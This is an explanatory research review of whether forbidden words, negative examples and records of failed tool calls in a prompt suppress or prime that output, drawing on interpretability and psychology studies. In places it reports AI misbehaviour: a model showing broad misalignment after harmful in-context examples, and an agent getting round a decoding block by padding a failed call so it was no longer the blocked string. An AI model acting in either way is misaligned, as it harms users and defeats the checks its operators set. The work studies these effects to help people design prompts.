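# Do examples of bad behaviour in a prompt suppress it or prime it?

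## Bad examples in prompts: the forms they take and how their effect is measured

A prompt is the text people give a language model to steer its replies. Prompts often contain examples of what their writers do not want, such as forbidden words, wrong answers or records of misconduct. Researchers have tested whether this material makes the unwanted output rarer or more common, and have found both effects.

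A shop's customer support bot might have a prompt that lists five phrases it must never use, including "we apologise for any inconvenience" and "your call is important to us". The shop's staff expect the list to suppress these phrases because it tells the bot exactly what to leave out. Someone who has seen language models repeat text from their prompts may expect the list to make the phrases more likely. The bot might never have produced some of them otherwise, and now all five are in the text it uses to generate every reply.

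AI companies write such lists too. In Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the instructions for the company's chat assistant, one line bars the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, because a reward signal in training had favoured creature metaphors. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a prohibition to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* lists the banned creatures as goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

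### Tokens, context and training

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how random the draw is.

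The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. This product shrinks quickly as the phrase gets longer, so researchers mostly work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which is a sum over the tokens. Natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a difference of 1 nat between two texts means that one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

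The context is all the text a model receives before it produces its next output, including instructions, examples, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. Anything in the context can shift the probabilities of the next token. A prompt can affect the output only in this way, because it doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

The way developers train these models gives some support to both expectations about the support bot. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations. A phrase that has already appeared in a document has a fair chance of appearing again, which supports the pessimist's expectation. In post-training, developers adjust the weights on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the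 replies they prefer more likely. They generally prefer replies that follow instructions, which supports the expectation of the shop's staff. According to the paper, the model is still predicting text after post-training, and the assistant's reply is its completion of the next turn in a dialogue.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its context, with no change to its weights. It occurs even in models that have only been pre-trained. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 experiment in which a prompt with fourteen sample conversations was enough to turn such a model into a rough assistant. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) uses the term in this sense. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) extends it to any case where earlier text helps to predict later text, which includes instruction following. The narrower sense is more useful for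 prompts with bad examples, because these prompts often contain an instruction as well, and the two may have opposite effects.

Examples also convey more than their author intends. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* describes examples with correct answers that make a model worse because their inputs look different from the question being asked. Whether an example is right or wrong therefore doesn't alone determine its effect.

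### Five forms of bad material

The shop's unwanted phrases could get into the bot's context in at least five ways.

The first form is a prohibition, an instruction not to say or do a particular thing. The lines about "genuinely" and about goblins are both prohibitions. A prohibition usually has to name what it forbids, though a writer can sometimes describe it instead.

A labelled negative example shows the model a whole sample of bad output, marked as wrong. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) uses such examples in *SMILE*, a method for models that answer questions about images. SMILE first runs the model on questions with known answers and stores each failure with both the right answer and the mistaken one. For each new question, it takes the model's first guess and looks up stored failures in which the model wrongly gave a similar answer. It adds these to the prompt, with both the mistaken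 and the right answers, under the heading "tricky examples that were previously confused with the predicted answer".

An unlabelled demonstration is an input-output pair included in the context as a sample of how to respond. Bad ones can easily get into a support bot's prompt by accident, for example if staff paste in twenty old chats to show the house style and half of them contain stock apologies.

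The model can also supply the bad example. If the bot apologises for any inconvenience in its second reply, that error stays in the context for the rest of the chat. Finally, the phrase may appear in a quoted document, such as a complaint the bot has looked up in which a customer mocks the shop's canned apologies.

The form of bad examples can matter a great deal even when their content stays the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of reckless financial advice into a Gemini model's context in several forms. They then asked 64 questions, most on other topics, and collected two replies to each. The outcome was emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour on unrelated questions after exposure to narrow bad examples.

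| Form of the eight harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Log of the assistant's earlier responses | 3.9% |
| Case reports about a third party | 0.8% |
| Labelled negative examples | 0% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |

These numbers come from one set of advice and one model, and Liu and colleagues found no comparable effect of demonstrations in GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Zero in 128 replies is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The experiment measured misconduct in general, not whether a labelled negative example makes the model more likely to reuse a particular phrase. Still, different kinds of bad examples in prompts need to be considered separately.

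### The choice of baseline

An output is primed when it becomes more likely because it, or something related to it, appears in the context. It is suppressed when an instruction, a label or a decoding rule makes it less likely. Both effects are measured against a baseline, and much of the disagreement about prohibitions comes from using different baselines.

Suppose the shop wants to keep the word "unfortunately" out of its replies. The word appears in 2% of replies when the prompt never mentions it, in 6% when the prompt mentions it neutrally (say, in a note that many complaints begin with "unfortunately"), and in 3% when the prompt forbids it.

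The prohibition suppresses the word relative to neutral mention, halving its rate (ln(3/6) = −0.69 nats), but primes it relative to not mentioning the word at all, raising the rate by half (ln(3/2) = +0.41 nats). Naming the word adds ln(6/2) = 1.10 nats and "do not" removes 0.69, which leaves a net increase of 0.41.

The right comparison depends on the decision. If the shop can leave the word out of the prompt, it should, since the prohibition leads to 100 extra uses over 10,000 replies. If the word will be in the context anyway because customers keep typing it, the 6% is closer to the real alternative, and the prohibition looks worth including. Ironic rebound means that an instruction to avoid something makes it more likely than if it had never come up, so testing for it requires a comparison with a prompt that never mentions the thing to be avoided.

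In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) used 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___", and measured the probability of the expected word with no instruction (P₀) and with an instruction not to use it (P₁). The difference P₀ − P₁ is the amount of suppression, and a negative value means the instruction made the word more likely. *Don't Say It!* (2026) uses a similar design based on the party game Taboo, where a player describes a word without using certain giveaway words. One prompt asks for a description in at most 30 words and does not mention the forbidden words, while the other adds the prohibition. Prompt writers can use such comparisons to decide whether to include a prohibition. But the comparisons do not show how much of a failure comes from naming the word and how much from a weak "do not", because they have no condition that mentions the word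 neutrally.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses two baselines, one more convincing than the other. Its suppression score is the log-probability of a word X in a prompt without the instruction, minus its log-probability in a prompt of the same length that includes "do not mention X". A negative score means rebound, where X is more likely with the instruction than without it. The figures for "unfortunately" would give ln(0.02) − ln(0.03) = −0.41.

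For the other measure, Mann and colleagues put up to 1,024 tokens of filler text after the instruction. They compared the word's probability at each filler length with its average probability after the longest fillers, reasoning that the instruction has worn off by then and the word has returned to its natural probability. But the mention of the word is also that far back. A word may well be more likely just after it is mentioned than a thousand tokens later, whether or not the prompt forbids it. Their main plot of rebound uses this second baseline, so at least part of the rebound it shows could be the ordinary effect of a recent mention.

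Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, come closest to a full set of comparisons. They wrote each prompt in five versions. One only asks the model to describe an arctic environment. The others each add a request to include a white bear, a ban on mentioning a white bear, a ban on alluding to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or a ban on mentioning flowers. The flower version is a useful control because it shows the effect of a prohibition regardless of its subject. The only version that mentions the bear without banning it asks the model to include it, which is a weakness because almost any prohibition would look effective by comparison.

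OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with every line containing "goblins" deleted from its instructions, so users can count how often the agent mentions goblins with and without the ban on mentioning them.

### Three levels of measurement

Studies also differ in what they measure. Some record the log-probability of the unwanted text, some examine the model's internal representation of it, and others count how often it appears in the output.

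Log-probability is the most sensitive of these, and it can detect shifts too small to show up in any reasonable number of sample replies. It can also make a shift with little practical effect look large. A word that goes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 gains 2.3 nats, though users will still almost never see it, while a word that goes from 50% to 90% gains only 0.6 nats, a change users will easily notice. Companies also do not always give access to log-probabilities. Asking the model in words how likely it finds a sentence is a poor replacement. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found such judgements inferior to the probabilities themselves.

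Researchers study a model's internal representations through its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They often use a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect from the activations whether a concept is present. A high probe score shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not act on it.

Users care about the actual output, which depends on how the software picks tokens. Rana took 16 random samples and one greedy answer for every prompt. A word with a 3% chance of being the answer will appear in about 3 of 100 plain random draws, but in no greedy answer if another word is more likely.

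Ramnauth and Scassellati measured representation and output in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the two came apart:

| Prompt version | Probe score for the concept (layer 4) | Outputs that name the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | 0.07 | 10.0% |
| Request to include it | 0.87 | 48.3% |
| Direct prohibition | 0.88 | 0% |

Inside the model, the forbidden concept was about as easy to detect as the requested one, but it never appeared in the analysed outputs. The probe scores come from the positions of the concept's own tokens, so a high score partly reflects the word's presence in the prompt. The zero rate in the output is also uncertain, because Ramnauth and Scassellati left outputs that named the concept out of their analyses of the prohibition. They report 375 outputs for the direct prohibition and 408 for each of the other two versions. If all 33 missing outputs had named the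 concept, the rate would be 8.1%, slightly below the 10.0% for silence.

An instruction can also lower a word's probability without changing the answer a user sees. Rana looked at prompts where the expected word had a probability of at least 80% without any instruction and where the greedy answer still contained it after the ban. In these failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average, which was too little to make another word the most likely choice.

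Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, measured one effect at all three levels. They used negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which pose a similar problem to prohibitions because the model has to avoid answering "Madrid". Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models still gave the original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases where they had answered the question correctly without the "not". At the level of probabilities, the researchers measured the gap between the log-probability of the alternative ("Paris") and that of the original answer, which is a better guide to the output than either number alone.

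They then took cases where the model had switched to a suitable alternative and subtracted from its activations the average change that negation makes at a given layer. At the most effective layer of one Gemma model, this restored the original answer, such as "Madrid", in up to 48.6% of cases. The change from negation therefore helps cause the output, but removing it was not enough to restore the original answer in more than half of the cases.

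## How text in the context makes itself more likely

Language models tend to repeat text from their context partly because some of their components copy it. Today's models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. A head gives each earlier token a weight, and the tokens with the highest weights contribute most to its output. Researchers often study a head by ablating it (switching it off) and seeing how the model's predictions change.

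### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of heads that continue a sequence the way it went before. If the context ends with "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the pair makes "sat" more likely as the next word in three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "sat" now also holds the information that "cat" came just before.
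2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, the induction head, gives a high weight to tokens that followed an earlier "cat". Here that is the first "sat".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "sat", which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

Once the second "sat" is in the text, the same steps make "on" more likely, and so on to the end of the sentence.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't be reproducing a phrase from its training data. If B follows A and A later appears again, the head makes B more likely, whatever A and B are.

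If the shop's prompt lists "we apologise for any inconvenience" as a banned phrase, an induction head has little to match until the bot has written the start of it. Once the bot has written "we apologise for", the head raises the probability of "any inconvenience" relative to "the delay". By this mechanism alone, the list does much less to make the bot start apologising.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. The heads form at the point in training where models suddenly get much better at using earlier text, and ablating them in small models greatly reduced this ability. Some heads matched similar tokens as well as identical ones, so they could continue patterns that weren't exact repeats. For large models, though, the evidence was mostly correlational.

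Later work narrowed the claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as translating into French. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (weights), using ten examples in each prompt. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy sharply. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, as long as the heads that belonged to both types were left in place.

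A bad demonstration can therefore affect a model through its exact words or through the task the model infers from it. If staff delete the stock phrases from the bot's sample chats, the induction heads can't copy those phrases. But if every sample still opens with some kind of apology, the bot may well keep apologising.

### Heads that copy wrong answers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined how wrong demonstrations affect models internally. They gave models text classification tasks with up to 40 demonstrations. The labels were either all correct or systematically swapped, so that every positive film review might be labelled "negative". Nothing in the prompt indicated that the labels were wrong. Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, classified an average of 65.5% of new texts correctly after correct demonstrations and 37.4% after swapped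 ones.

Halawi and colleagues then extracted a provisional answer at each layer by converting that layer's activations into probabilities the way the model does after its final layer. Up to about layer 13 of GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped labels. After that, it rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. When the researchers removed everything after layer 16, accuracy with swapped labels rose to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct labels dropped by only 1.5 points. Removing only the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well.

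Some of these late heads attended to the labels of earlier examples in the same category as the new one, and made those labels more likely. In a toy task that labelled vegetables as "sport", such a head would make "sport" a more likely label for "beet". Halawi and colleagues called these false induction heads. They used the toy task to pick the five strongest, about 1% of the heads in GPT-J, and ablated them. This closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with swapped labels across the 14 datasets. Ablating five random heads barely helped.

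More than half of the gap remained, so these heads explain only part of it. The heads matched examples by category rather than exact wording, which suggests that rephrasing a bad example won't always stop a model from copying its answer.

### Repetition and copy suppression

Each repetition of a text also makes the next one more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated sentences up to 100 times in a model's context and recorded each token's probability every time. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". One earlier appearance of the sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, even in sentences made of random words. The probabilities rose further with more repetitions, then levelled off.

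Sentences that were more likely at the start gained probability faster when repeated and reached higher levels. This helps to explain why greedy decoding gets stuck. It produces likely sentences, which gain the most from being in the context, and after a few repetitions the model can't easily leave the loop. In one sample from Xu and colleagues, the model repeated a sentence about the location of a lunar crater until the end of the text. Human writers rarely do this, and only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used repeat the one before.

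If the same holds for chat models, stock apologies are a particular problem for the shop because they are already likely phrases. However, Xu and colleagues used a model with 750 million parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. They also weakened the effect by training the model to give a sentence a lower probability each time it was repeated. The model then repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text no worse.

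Some heads counteract copying. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", because the word has just appeared. The head then gives a high weight to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. On ordinary web text, this process accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. They also found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker cases in the Pythia family of models.

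Copy suppression occurs when the model is about to repeat a word from the context, whether or not the prompt forbids that word. It also means that ablation experiments may understate how much a copying head does. When researchers remove a head that copies a word, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the final prediction changes by less than the copying head contributed. In one task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of this kind of compensation to two suppressing heads.

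With some heads promoting repetition and others opposing it, the net effect has to come from measurement.

### Failed tool calls

Records of failed tool calls offer a good test of whether examples of bad output suppress it or prime it. AI agents act through tool calls, which are written commands that software carries out, such as a command to look up a contact. When a call fails, the software usually adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue, so the model has an example of bad output clearly marked as a failure. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this record makes the model less likely to write the same call again.

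Gumaan defines the corrective gain, G, as the drop in the log-probability of the failed call once the record is in the context:

G = log P(call | context) − log P(call | context + call + error)

A positive G means that the record discourages the call, as intended. A negative G means that it encourages the call. To find out why, Gumaan also measured the call's probability when the software gives a neutral reply such as "Call recorded", which says nothing about success or failure. This splits the effect into two terms:

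- **Copying term** = log P(call | context + call + neutral reply) − log P(call | context)
- **Meaning term** = log P(call | context + call + error) − log P(call | context + call + neutral reply)

The two terms add up to −G. The neutral reply plays the same part as the neutral mention of "unfortunately" in the shop's example.

Suppose an agent has to list the events on a certain day. The correct call is `list_events(date='2026-09-19')`, but the agent writes `list_events(date='September 19, 2026')`, which fails because of the date format. Before the attempt, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, gave the failed call a log-probability of −20. This starting value is invented, but the shifts below are the averages Gumaan measured for that model across all its tool calls.

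| Context | Log-probability of the failed call |
|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −20.00 |
| Call and neutral reply | −10.09 |
| Call and error message | −6.09 |

The copying term is −10.09 − (−20.00) = 9.91 nats, and the meaning term is −6.09 − (−10.09) = 4.00 nats. G is −20.00 − (−6.09) = −13.91, so the record makes the failed call about 1.1 million times as likely. With the record, the call's probability is still only e^−6.09, or about 0.2%.

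Gumaan tested six instruction-tuned models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the first setting, a simulated office with twelve tools, Gumaan created the failing calls by making fixed changes to correct ones, such as misspelling the tool's name or leaving out an argument. This let every model in a given comparison face the same mistakes. The second setting, program repair, covered only three of the models. The failed action was a whole Python function with one bug, and the error message was the real output from running it.

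The gain was negative for every model in both settings, and averaged −17.38 nats for tool calls. Per token of the action, the shift towards repetition was about 1.03 nats in both settings, which makes each token about 2.8 times as likely. For every model, the failed action became more likely in at least 90% of tool-call items.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 0.06 to 0.54. This share leaves out everything else the model could write, so it isn't the probability that the model repeats the call. Under greedy decoding, the models wrote the failed call word for word in an average of 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The two smallest models repeated it in more than 40% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

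Copying accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls. The error message itself made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it names the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the error message made the failed program slightly less likely, but copying had a far larger effect. When Gumaan replaced the error with a success message for the same call, the call's log-probability changed by less than 1 nat on average.

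Including the failed call in the record made the correct call more likely by 4.3 nats on average, but the failed call gained about 13 nats more than that. The record therefore shifted the choice towards the failed call, rather than raising the probability of all similar calls equally. Gumaan also tested a record in which a different wrong call had failed. The original failed call was then 13.7 nats less likely than when the record contained it, so much of the effect depends on the particular string.

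Neither a very short error message nor a long one with a hint about the correct arguments had a measurable effect, but quoting the failed call again in the message made a repeat 0.7 nats more likely. A second identical failure added 3.3 nats to the effect of the first, and three failures together added 4.0. This resembles the levelling off that Xu and colleagues found, although here an error message followed every repetition.

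### Remedies for repeated calls

Since most of the effect came from the failed call's wording, Gumaan replaced the call with a short description of the failure, such as that a call to `find_contact` had failed because of an unrecognised argument name. The software generated this description from its own error data. The replacement removed 76% of the effect on tool calls. In program repair it reversed the effect, making the failed program less likely than before the attempt. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, which suggests that the benefit came from leaving out the call, not from the explanation.

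An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help on this measure. It changed the log-probability of the failed call by +0.07 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.21.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions in 24 office tasks, using greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. The table shows how often a failed action exactly repeated an earlier failed one, how often the agent ran out of steps after repeating itself, and how many tasks it solved.

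| What the software did after a failure | Exact repeats among failed actions | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Added a "do not repeat" instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Deleted the failed step | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Kept the record but blocked the call during decoding | 8% | 12% | 42% |
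| Used a description and blocked the call | 7% | 4% | 33% |

Deleting the failed step led to by far the most repetition, because it restored the context that had produced the failed call, and greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same context. The task and the tool descriptions may also lead the model to repeat the mistake, even when the failed call isn't in the context. A useful record of the failure therefore has to change the context without including the failed call.

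Deletion may be less harmful when random sampling allows the next attempt to differ. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested agents in eight environments at a temperature of 0.8. Whenever the history reached twelve rounds, they deleted all but the latest one. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.1 on average with this method and 64.6 with its full history, while Qwen3-8B scored 68.9 and 54.4. They deleted successful steps as well as failed ones and used different tasks from Gumaan's, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

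Blocking failed calls also had a limit. The software kept a list of them and prevented the model from writing the last token needed to complete any of them. In one task, the model then wrote the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument, which made the call different from the blocked one but no better.

None of the methods that clearly reduced repetition increased the share of tasks solved. About 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the software expected a call, and changing the failure record was unlikely to fix that. The "do not repeat" instruction did raise the share of tasks solved by 17 percentage points (interval 4 to 33), but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to explain the increase, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation. The differences in success need replication because the study used one small model and 24 tasks.

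### Larger models

Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents. Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect shrank from 1.21 nats per token at 135 million parameters to 0.71 at 1.7 billion. The drop came from weaker copying, as the copying term fell from 21.7 to 11.7 nats. The meaning term stayed at a little over 2 nats, so the error message did no more to discourage a repeat in the larger model.

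A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. But leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects it as a prediction. Measuring the split takes only a few hundred model runs, but it requires access to log-probabilities.

The nearest evidence on larger models is a count of repeated tool calls, which doesn't show whether a model was copying the earlier text or responding to its meaning. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often an agent made the same tool call with the same arguments at least twice in a task. On questions that required several searches, this happened in 45.5% of tasks with Gemini-3-Flash and 39.5% with GPT-5-mini, but in under 1% with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B. Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably prevent repeated calls,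 and the large differences between models make it risky to extend Gumaan's results to any particular one.

These figures come from agents that chose one call at a time. When Otani and colleagues had the agents plan all their calls in advance and revise the plan only after a failure, the rates fell to 5.9% for Gemini-3-Flash and 6.3% for GPT-5-mini. The earlier calls and their results were still in the context when the agents revised their plans, so the presence of a failed call alone can't explain the high rates. However, agents that plan ahead also make fewer decisions, so they have fewer chances to repeat a call.

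How much a model repeats itself in longer conversations may also depend little on the quality of what came before. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) measured how similar a model's answer was in meaning to its previous one, and found no significant difference between good and bad conversation histories. This measure doesn't show word-for-word copying. Staying close to a good answer is often sensible, but after a bad answer the same tendency can carry reasoning errors into the next attempt.

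## Whether telling a model to avoid a concept activates it

Copying can make a word more likely whether or not the prompt forbids that word. Some researchers suspect that telling a model to avoid a concept has a further effect, making the model represent the concept more strongly. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear often keep thinking of one.

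### White bears in people

The best-known evidence is a 1987 experiment that Wegner, Schneider and colleagues reported in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*. They had 34 students sit alone and say whatever came to mind. Half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the tasks in reverse order. Everyone rang a bell whenever they thought of the bear, and the researchers counted the rings and the spoken mentions.

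| Group | Bear thoughts while suppressing | Bear thoughts while trying to have them |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Suppressed second | 7.3 | 16.4 |

While suppressing the thought, the students still had it more than once a minute, but about a third as often as when they were trying to think of the bear. Paradoxically, students who had just suppressed the thought had it 22.1 times in the next five minutes, against 16.4 for those who started by thinking of the bear. The experiment had no group that heard nothing about bears, though such students would presumably have thought of them very rarely.

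Wegner later explained such effects with two processes. To suppress a thought, people deliberately search for something else to think about, which takes effort. Meanwhile, an automatic process keeps checking for the unwanted thought with almost no effort. The search usually keeps the thought away. But if people are under time pressure or busy memorising a number, the search falters while the checking continues, so the unwanted thought should come up more often.

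Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) tested this prediction in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* by pooling 31 studies. They compared people who suppressed a thought with people who concentrated on it. Without mental load, the thought was much less frequent or accessible in the suppressors (−1.38 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −1.84 to −0.93). Under load, it was somewhat more frequent or accessible in them (0.34, from 0.07 to 0.61). The surge after people stopped suppressing the thought was small (0.19), and it no longer differed significantly from zero once they corrected for bias from small studies.

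Even the positive result under load may come partly from the comparison group failing at its own task, because load also makes it harder to concentrate on a thought. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, describes the results in this field as "highly inconsistent" and heavily influenced by experimental artefacts. The effect in humans is therefore weaker and more conditional than its fame suggests.

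### Why the analogy is loose

Wegner's theory depends on competition between an effortful process and an automatic one. A transformer has no obvious counterpart to this. It runs the same layers for every token, however hard the task is, and doesn't tire. The forbidden word also stays in the context, where attention heads can read it at every step, so the model doesn't need a separate process to keep bringing it back.

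The surge after suppression has no clear counterpart in language models either. On Wegner's account, a person trying not to think about the bear might look at a computer in the room, which later reminds them of it. A language model's weights don't change during a chat, so such an association wouldn't carry over to a new chat without the old text.

Given these differences, an experiment would support something like Wegner's monitoring process if it showed that a prohibition activates a concept more than a neutral mention does.

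### ReboundBench

Mann and colleagues looked for the effect with ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts built from a template. Each prompt gives a topic, forbids a word and continues with filler text, which is meant to stand in for mental load. For example, a prompt might ask for a text about farm animals, forbid "sheep", and continue with a remark about cows and pigs. Some fillers stay on the topic, some are grammatical but have little content, and some repeat the surrounding text.

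They measured the probability of the forbidden word in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, and report rebound in all but GPT-OSS-20B. Averaged over all lengths of on-topic filler, and counting only increases, the forbidden word gained about 4.3 bits in Bloom-560M, making it about 19 times as likely, and 0.1 bits in GPT-OSS-20B. With repetitive filler, it gained nothing in GPT-OSS-20B.

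These gains are measured against prompts with the longest fillers, and that comparison can't separate rebound from ordinary priming by a recent mention. Several details of the results suggest that priming accounts for most of the gains. Five of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small and Bloom-560M, were not trained to follow instructions. For these models, "do not mention sheep" is mainly text containing the word "sheep", yet they showed some of the largest effects.

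The rebound also faded quickly as the filler got longer, whereas Wegner predicted that more load would make an unwanted thought harder to keep out. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and filler type, the gain had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of filler lengths. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B with repetitive filler, which showed no rebound. These detailed results conflict with the paper's abstract, which says that rebound intensifies with longer distractors.

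On-topic filler also did not reliably do the most harm, contrary to what the theory of interference would suggest. It produced the largest total gain in only five of the nine models. In Bloom-560M, repetition produced a slightly larger gain.

GPT-OSS-20B, which barely showed the effect, is harder to interpret. Neither its training in following instructions nor its size explains the difference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B had such training too and did show the effect, and GPT-NeoX-20B, which is about as large, had one of the strongest effects. Mann and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a larger share of synthetic training data or a different architecture, but they didn't test either explanation.

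They also looked for the components responsible, but only in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They switched off each of its more than 1,000 attention heads in turn and recorded how the forbidden word's probability changed. About 27% of the heads made the word more likely and 30% made it less likely, but most of these effects were tiny. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13 of 32, and the strongest amplifying heads were around layers 12 to 17.

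This is good evidence that a few heads in the middle of the model strongly affect the forbidden word's probability, but it doesn't show that they respond to the prohibition. In a prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding them, heads that copy recent words would also raise the word's probability, and heads that suppress copying would lower it. Running the same test on such a prompt would distinguish between the two explanations.

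### Probes for a forbidden concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested the stronger claim more directly, because their prompts included a request to mention the concept as well as a prohibition. They used 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, in 136 contexts, with five versions of each prompt, for a total of 680 prompts.

How much a prohibition appears to activate a concept depends on which activations the probe reads. At the concept's own tokens, the largest difference between a forbidden concept and an absent one was 2.66 standard deviations. When activations were averaged over all tokens, it was 2.11, with mean probe scores of 0.16 for an absent concept, 0.79 for a forbidden one and 0.76 for a requested one.

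The average over all tokens still includes the tokens that name the concept, so both results partly reflect the word's presence in the prompt and give little information about what "do not" adds.

Reading only the last token largely avoids this problem. The difference between forbidden and absent concepts then shrank to 0.72 standard deviations. At layer 3, where this difference was largest, the mean scores were 0.39 for absent, 0.67 for forbidden and 0.37 for requested. Here the forbidden concept was clearly easier to detect than the requested one, as the strong white bear claim predicts.

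Word order offers a simpler explanation, though. The sample prohibition, "Do not mention white bear", ends with the concept, while the sample request, "Include white bear in the description", has three more words after it. The last token is therefore much closer to the concept in the prohibition. In deeper layers, the score at the last token fell for the forbidden concept but stayed high for the requested one.

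Overall, scores were highest when the concept was requested, lower when it was forbidden, and lowest when it was absent, with the forbidden scores much closer to the requested ones. At the concept's own tokens, for example, the layer 12 scores were 0.90, 0.83 and 0.14, respectively. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that the concept persists under a prohibition, but that their results don't consistently support the stronger claim.

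They tried to rule out the effect of the name by forbidding a description instead, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The same order appeared in three models. These are average probe scores across layers, with the activations averaged over all tokens:

| Model | Concept absent | Description forbidden | Concept requested by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
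| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

A model can evidently represent a polar bear from a description alone. But the description should have this effect with or without a prohibition. No prompt gave the description without forbidding the concept, so the difference from the absent condition can't be attributed to the prohibition.

On average, attention heads gave the concept's tokens slightly less weight when the prompt forbade the concept than when it requested it. Some heads in the middle layers gave them more. One of these, in layer 14, also gave them more weight when the prompt forbade the concept than when it forbade something unrelated, although that comparison rests on only seven pairs of prompts. These heads might help the model keep to the prohibition, but the model wasn't tested without them.

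Ramnauth and Scassellati then tested whether the forbidden concept still influenced the text by scoring how close each output was to it in meaning. Outputs written under a prohibition averaged 0.284, compared with 0.275 when the prompt never mentioned the concept and 0.395 when the prompt asked for it. For self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead.

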